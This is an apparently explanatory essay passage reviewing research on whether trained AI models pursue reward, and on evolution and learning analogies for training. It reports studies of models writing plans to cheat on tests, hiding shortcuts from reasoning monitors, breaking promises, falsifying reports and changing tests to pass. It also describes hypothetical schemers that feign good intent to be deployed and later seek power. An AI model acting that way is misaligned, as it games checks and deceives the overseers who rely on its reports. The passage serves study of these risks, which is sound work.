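- *Kludges* combine narrower motivations and rules that apply in different situations and together earn the maximum reward.

A kludge can consist of habits, pursuit of correlates, or both. Schemers and reward-seekers would both aim at the score in training, but for different reasons. Mallen and Shlegeris expect fitness-seekers to keep following local incentives after deployment and schemers to seek power. They make no general prediction for kludges, because some would behave much as they did in training and others might try to take over.

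Developers could try to expose reward-seekers by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept even if this makes developers less willing to deploy it. A policy that does what its developers intend has reason to refuse, but so does a schemer, because it wants to be deployed. Refusing would therefore be weak evidence of good intentions.

A motivation's fitness only partly predicts whether a trained model will have it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare fitness to evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which must be combined with how likely each motivation was to begin with. Current models often finish training without discovering forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, so their motivations need not be the fittest possible.

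Varied training favors general motivations. If a policy enters an unfamiliar environment and knows what will earn reward there, a general aim of getting reward can guide it before it has developed a suitable habit. But habits are quicker to execute, and a few narrow motivations may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Many possible long-term goals would also lead a policy to scheme. A commenter objected that the number of such goals means little without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.

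*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, extends the argument for reward-seeking to closely related fitness-seeking motivations. Reward-seeking is plausible because it is simple and requires no reasoning about a further goal, and some of these other motivations share those advantages. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that this model leaves out how an AI's reflection on its own motives might change them.

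### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues that reasoning models trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote that they intended to cheat. A model that plans to pass the tests without doing the task, and then carries out the plan, is not just making an honest mistake about how to do the task. But the plan is equally consistent with a policy that pursues passing tests and one that pursues the score.

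Even a model's explicit reference to reward is ambiguous. Turner points out that the model might use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeat a way of talking about AI that it learned from text. It might also pursue reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) treats some of these possibilities separately. In its prompts, a user claims to be one of the model's graders. Another model records whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test. A model could mention the claim only to reject it, so counting mentions would overstate the grader's influence.

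A model's written reasoning can also leave out considerations that affect its behaviour. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions directed at graders in 39–42%.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to that reasoning. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

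A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes, adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
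| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any production model.

This result doesn't require a model that deliberately hides its plans. The penalty makes certain words less rewarding, so training can suppress them while leaving the behaviour in place. A habitual policy could learn to omit those words the same way it learned the shortcuts.

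Researchers can look for unspoken considerations in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. This shows that a policy can represent a scorer without writing about it, but the representation might not affect what the policy does.

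In work on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic researchers altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it score well. This doesn't establish that the model valued the score for its own sake, because a model pursuing another goal could also use knowledge of the grader.

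### Changing what a model believes about its scorer

To test whether beliefs about the scorer guide behaviour, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs. They trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties preferred but did not show models acting on those preferences. Describing the scorer in a prompt instead might have made the model suspect a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

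One copy of the model learned that the scorer preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. Without these conflicting preferences, a model might assume that users liked whatever the scorer liked, and choose the scorer's style to please users.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this mainly to incomplete training, but it also shows that the measurement can mislead when a disposition is weak.

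The next experiment tested checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would help it complete the work. One set of documents described a scorer that rewarded completing tasks and company leaders who valued honesty. In the other set, the scorer rewarded honesty and the leaders valued completing tasks.

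| Checkpoint | Broke promise when scorer favoured completion | Broke promise when scorer favoured honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate $R$ are $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. Højmark and colleagues use this scale for coding style because differences in percentages are compressed near 0% and 100%. Here, the effect of beliefs about the scorer is much larger in the late checkpoint when measured in log-odds.

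The late checkpoint largely followed the scorer's supposed preference, even though the documents described company leaders who wanted the opposite. A policy that broke promises purely out of habit, or that pursued task completion regardless of the scorer, should have behaved similarly in both conditions. The results showed the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

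Højmark and colleagues also measured neutral choices of coding style at four stages of the run. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the tendency to side with the scorer increased during training, while choices between other parties changed much less, so a general increase in obedience is an unlikely explanation. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations but mixed on the other two, so the effect depends on the task.

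Training that rewards cheating can strengthen the effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to bypass coding tasks by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version and averaged the difference between opposite beliefs about the scorer's preferred code style:

| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
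| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the large increase for gpt-oss-120b suggests it had learned more than a particular trick. Kimi K2.5 had also learned to cheat, but its sensitivity to the scorer remained low. That fits habits or trying to pass tests better than it fits pursuing the reward, though documents about OpenAI's grader may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

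A November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding cheating in training could cause misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model from this research that sought to cheat in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. Cheating can therefore spread beyond the training tasks without becoming the model's motive in every situation.

Current evidence suggests that policies have a mixture of motives, which varies between models and tasks. The late o3 checkpoint provides the strongest evidence of a policy that aims at the score, at least in the tasks tested. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively to make the method work, and they studied only one full training run. Their fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The findings do not establish that a released model would behave the same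 way after safety training.

They also do not meet Turner's standard for a model whose primary aim is reward, which requires the model to prefer reward over task completion in diverse situations and to try to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise test, the scorer rewarded completing the task, so the model did not have to choose between reward and task completion.

The experiments also cannot distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some further goal. Both would change their behaviour when they believed the scorer had changed, but they might act very differently from each other once no scorer could affect them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that motives may change during deployment, as copies of a model influence one another through shared context, so a test before deployment may not predict what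 the model will pursue later.

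## Which part of biology corresponds to training

Writers on alignment often cite biology as a precedent when they argue about what a trained model will pursue, and they match biology to machine learning in two ways. In the *evolution pairing*, natural selection corresponds to training, fitness to the training score and the animal to the trained model. In the *learning pairing*, an animal's learning during its life corresponds to training, and its reward system to the reward model.

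| | Evolution pairing | Learning pairing | Training on a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stands for the developers' intent | Fitness, since selection has no separate aim | Fitness, which shaped the reward system | What the developers want |
| What receives a score | Inherited variants, by the offspring they leave | Actions and their results, by how rewarding they are | Responses, by the reward model's output |
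| How often feedback arrives | Once a generation | Many times a day | At every training step |
| Who can correct the score | Nobody, and offspring need no correcting | Natural selection, over generations | Developers, by collecting new judgements |

If training is compared to evolution, the goal and the score are the same, so the only possible gap is between that score and what the animal pursues. The score can differ from the goal if training is instead compared to an animal's learning, because an experience can be rewarding without helping the animal reproduce. Similarly, a reward model can give a high score to a bad response.

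### Evolution as training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known case that training corresponds to evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page in its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, begins by describing how squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived the winter slightly more often, and how that urge became a compulsion over many generations.

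Squirrels hide nuts by instinct. In principle, a squirrel could do it as part of a plan to survive until spring, mate and pass on its genes, but such a plan requires concepts like winter and mating. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have had those concepts. Natural selection found the instinct because it was much easier to find than the plan. The instinct works without any understanding, though not very well. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover upwards of 70% of the nuts they had hidden.

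They think *gradient descent*, the standard training algorithm, has a similar tendency. It repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that improves the model's score. This strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces useful behaviour, even if the result is a drive that nobody intended. Their example is that training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired a basic impulse to flatter, which persists even when a user is at risk of psychosis. The training data are also ambiguous, because they fit both a model that helps people and one that gets people to say it has helped.

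Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare developers to natural selection. Developers can select for the behaviour they want, but they don't know which internal structures produce it.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, adds a mathematical argument: under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. Price's equation shows why. If the number of offspring $w$ changes almost linearly with a trait $z$ across the population, and offspring resemble their parents exactly, then

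$$\Delta \bar z \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z)}{\bar w}\,\frac{dw}{dz}, \qquad \Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{dS}{d\theta}.$$

The right-hand equation is gradient descent on a single parameter $\theta$, with training score $S$ and step size $\eta$. The trait's variance in the population acts as part of the step size. With a variance of 0.5, an average of 2 offspring per animal, and 0.2 more offspring for each extra unit of the trait, the trait's average rises by 0.05 in a generation.

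This resemblance is real, but it concerns how fast a trait changes and in which direction. We can't infer from it what goals the resulting animal or model will have. The two processes also differ because selection changes genes, from which each brain must then develop, while gradient descent changes the model's parameters directly.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this difference on another page of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes at two bits per base, and selection could add only a few bits per generation. For every batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of the model's billions or trillions of parameters would have affected its predictions.

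They draw a pessimistic lesson from this. A small genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes produced people who genuinely care about honesty. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly conversation without friendliness. That may be right, but it weakens the squirrel example. If the genome's limited capacity strongly shaped which motives evolved, it may also help explain why animals did not evolve to care about fitness, and a model's parameters are far less limited.

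### Whether people kept evolution's goal

The supplement's *A lot of people want kids* responds to the objection that evolution may not have failed by its own standard, since many people want children. It argues that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and births per woman in the most industrialized regions have fallen from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a safe treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecules. They expect parents would eventually welcome it for their children, which would show that people care about having children rather than spreading their DNA.

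*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from 2026, objects that selection favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal gains no fitness by packing spare copies of its DNA into every cell. The thought experiment does not specify whether the new molecules would pass the parents' traits on to later generations. If they did, the parents would have lost nothing that selection favours. The objection also does not address the falling birth rate. A commenter on the essay judged that people have far more babies than chance would predict but far fewer than the optimum, and thought that calling this "aligned" or "misaligned" was a matter of interpretation.

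*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that partial agreement between goals is not reassuring, because the best option by any standard is often extreme and similar standards tend to diverge at extremes. Soares's argument implies that a small mismatch in training could become large once a system leaves its training conditions and optimizes hard. This is a stronger claim than the one Sotala accepted, that old behaviour may stop serving its old purpose.

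Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that selection could not have made people care about fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so people could not vary in how much they valued it. In Price's equation, a trait that doesn't vary has zero covariance with offspring number, so selection cannot change it. A language model, in contrast, can learn what helpfulness means from text before anyone rewards it for being helpful.

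One reply is that our ancestors did understand what grandchildren were, and the number of grandchildren someone has tracks fitness much better than sweetness or status does. Selection could have made people plan their whole lives around having more grandchildren, but it didn't. A learner can therefore have a suitable concept without adopting it as a goal, but we can't infer from this example how often that would happen in training, where developers can directly reward the use of the concept.

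After the book appeared, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered each of them. Three of the exchanges bear on whether a model will keep its goal:

- The blogger pointed out that developers try to get good behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, whereas evolution made no preparations for contraception. Harms agrees that foresight helps, but doubts that it will extend to technologies nobody has invented. He imagines a digital copy of a person who alters their own mind to want nothing but accounting work, and says that almost none of a language model's training bears on how to treat such a being.
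- The blogger argued that evolution selected for fitness and not for caring about fitness. Harms answers that reinforcement learning is the same, since reward depends on what an agent does and not on what it believes.
- The blogger thought that trained agents stray from their objective less often than animals do, even in familiar conditions. Harms calls the comparison unfair, because animals live in a much messier world than most trained agents.

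Harms's answer about beliefs is the strongest, because policies with different motives can write the same response. The blogger had also asked which AI behaviours correspond to the human liking for sex. Harms suggested politeness, ending answers with a question and telling people what they want to hear. These are all associated with good results in training but would make poor ultimate goals. He accepts that evolution, unlike AI training, had no intelligent designer who could check the results, anticipate problems and adapt.

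### Learning within a life as training

Steven Byrnes proposed a different match in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means AI with human-level general intelligence. He compares the genome to the code engineers write to train a model, an animal's learning to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained model. Natural selection has no counterpart in the training run, because engineers write the code.

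He argues that automated search is good at finding programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run on a large cluster, but they rely on a few simple principles. Searching for one from scratch, as evolution did, would therefore use a lot of computation to find something that engineers can write themselves.

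Byrnes was forecasting how people would build AGI, and said he had no idea which route would be safer. His description fits current training in that people write the learning algorithm, but they don't write the policy's habits and motives and can't identify them by reading the code. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept much of what he says about engineering and still worry about what training will produce.

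Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) adds an argument about feedback. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its alignment fails to keep up. Arguments for it often cite the rapid rise of human abilities. Pope points out that the animals of one generation take many billions of learning steps in total, then lose what they learned when they die. In the same period, selection makes one small change to the balance of inherited traits. In training, by contrast, each step changes the model's parameters, and the next step starts from there.

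Pope had already argued in 2022 that human learning offers more evidence than evolution about how an AI's values will relate to its training. Billions of people have learned values from different experiences, and researchers can study them today, but the human species evolved only once. As a rough estimate, he gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

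Pope concluded in 2023 that people should not use human evolution to forecast AI development, even as an illustration. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this a leap. He argued that a historical case can still be evidence when we know the mechanism behind it, and that a rule excluding such cases would exclude most historical comparisons. Mowshowitz is right, but the difference in feedback that Pope identified is a good reason to give human evolution little weight in predicting a particular training run.

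Pairing training with learning also introduces a score that can be wrong. According to *Biomimetic alignment*, an animal's reward signals are its brain's best guess, based on cues, at what is worth pursuing. Suppose a fish's brain rewarded swimming towards large animals with sharp teeth. Learning would make the fish better at reaching predators, and only selection among fish with different reward systems could correct the mistake.

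This pairing is not necessarily more comforting than the other. One commenter who favours it imagined a designer who builds the first humans for life on the savannah. She gives them a reward for sweet food, a penalty for injury and an urge to explore, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, they are drinking cola, exploring video games indoors and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She could not have predicted this, even though she chose every reward herself.

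People also don't simply pursue reward. In Pope's example, most people would refuse to press a button that gave them as much reward as possible but killed someone they loved. They would act on values they had already learned, even if that meant less reward in the future. So the learning pairing can also provide evidence on whether a learner will adopt its score as a goal, and human behaviour suggests that it often won't.

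### Breeding and the choice of score

Neither pairing includes an equivalent of the developers who choose the score. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay from about January 2026, therefore compares training to dog breeding. Breeders can choose which behaviour to favour and which surroundings to test it in, whereas a person cannot easily change what their brain finds rewarding, even when it rewards cruelty or cheating. After some ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked.

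According to the essay, gradient descent should do better still, because it adjusts every parameter directly instead of waiting for a useful mutation. But the essay's claim that trainers have complete control over the reward function is too strong when that function is a learned reward model. Developers choose which responses people compare and how to fit the model, but not which errors it makes. More precise adjustments help a policy learn what the model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake, but they add no information about quality beyond what the comparisons provided.

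The breeder who selected petrels by how strongly they followed dimethyl sulfide also had complete control over the score, but that control helped only as far as the breeder knew what to favour. Dog breeders have an advantage because they live with their dogs and soon find out whether a tame-looking puppy has grown into a dog that bites.

### Which conclusions each pairing supports

The analogy between evolution and training shows that a trained system will not necessarily have the goal it was scored on in training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this conclusion but considers it about the strongest that evolution can support.

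Comparing training to evolution doesn't show what happens when a learner is trained hard on a flawed score, because the number of offspring is not flawed in the same way. Further selection tends to make harmful mistakes rarer, but a learner can make them more often the longer it trains on a flawed reward model.

Evidence about a flawed score has to come from a learner or a searcher, such as a rat that learns to prefer saccharin to glucose. Petrels misled by the smell of plastic would also qualify if they learned to seek the smell, or if they compared patches of sea and chose the one that smelled strongest. More learning or comparison could then lead them to swallow more plastic.

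If a petrel instead turns towards the smell by a fixed rule, its behaviour illustrates distribution shift. The petrel is also another evolved animal that doesn't calculate its fitness, but its behaviour isn't evidence that optimizing a proxy harder makes the proxy fail, whichever pairing one prefers.

### From sweeteners to reward models

A common inference starts from the fact that humans like sweeteners and concludes that a trained AI will exploit its reward model. With the missing steps written out, it runs as follows:

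| Step | What compares the alternatives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People who liked sweet food left more descendants | Natural selection | Offspring |
| 2. People now choose sweeteners that supply almost no energy | The eater | Taste |
| 3. So optimizing for a goal produces a creature that exploits a proxy for it | Not specified | Not specified |
| 4. Developers train a model on a reward model's score | The training algorithm | The reward model's output |
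| 5. So the trained model will exploit its reward model | The training algorithm or the trained model | The reward model's output |

The optimizer and the score both change between steps 1 and 2, as in Garrabrant's two sentences about sugar. Step 3 then describes the two processes as one. This makes it easy to match both evolution with training and taste with the reward model, although these matches belong to different pairings.

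If we keep to the evolution pairing throughout, the reward model's score corresponds to the number of offspring. Someone who drinks a diet cola is pursuing something that used to go with having more descendants. The drink brings them no extra descendants, so they are not exploiting the score. Likewise, a trained model may keep pursuing something that used to earn a high score after it has stopped doing so. Such a model would be neglecting its reward model, which is nearly the opposite of step 5.

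The policy that learned to apologize because its reward model favoured apologies can illustrate both conclusions. If the developers replace the reward model with one that penalizes apologies, without training the policy further, and the policy keeps apologizing, it scores badly, like the cola drinker in the evolution pairing. If they keep the old reward model and continue training, the apologies may spread to responses where they help no one. The policy would then be exploiting a flawed score, which corresponds to the rat learning to prefer saccharin.

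Pairing learning with training therefore gives a better version of the argument. It drops step 1 and starts with an animal whose reward system overrates a sweetener. Learning strengthens the animal's preference for the sweetener, and training can similarly make an overrated response more common. Learning corresponds to training throughout, and the reward system corresponds to the reward model. Rats are a better example than people because many people choose sweeteners to avoid calories.

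Even this version supports only "may", not "will", because it depends on three conditions. First, the learner has to encounter the overrated option. Experimenters gave the rats saccharin, and food companies put sweeteners in the shops, but a policy must write an overrated response itself before training can make that response more likely. Second, the error must outweigh the accurate parts of the score, such as the reward Holman's rats got from food in the stomach. Third, the error must last long enough for the learner to exploit it, and developers may retrain the reward model first.

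"Exploit" is also ambiguous. If step 5 means that the model itself looks for ways to raise the score, the optimizer changes again, from the training algorithm to the trained model. The experiments that altered o3's beliefs about its scorer are relevant to that claim, but a rat's preference for saccharin is not.

We also have direct measurements of what happens when developers optimize against a flawed reward model. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution when such evidence exists to estimating a current war's casualties from the average for all wars when reports from that war are available. The same objection applies to the sweetener analogy, because the evidence in Gao and colleagues' curves doesn't depend on how animals respond to saccharin.
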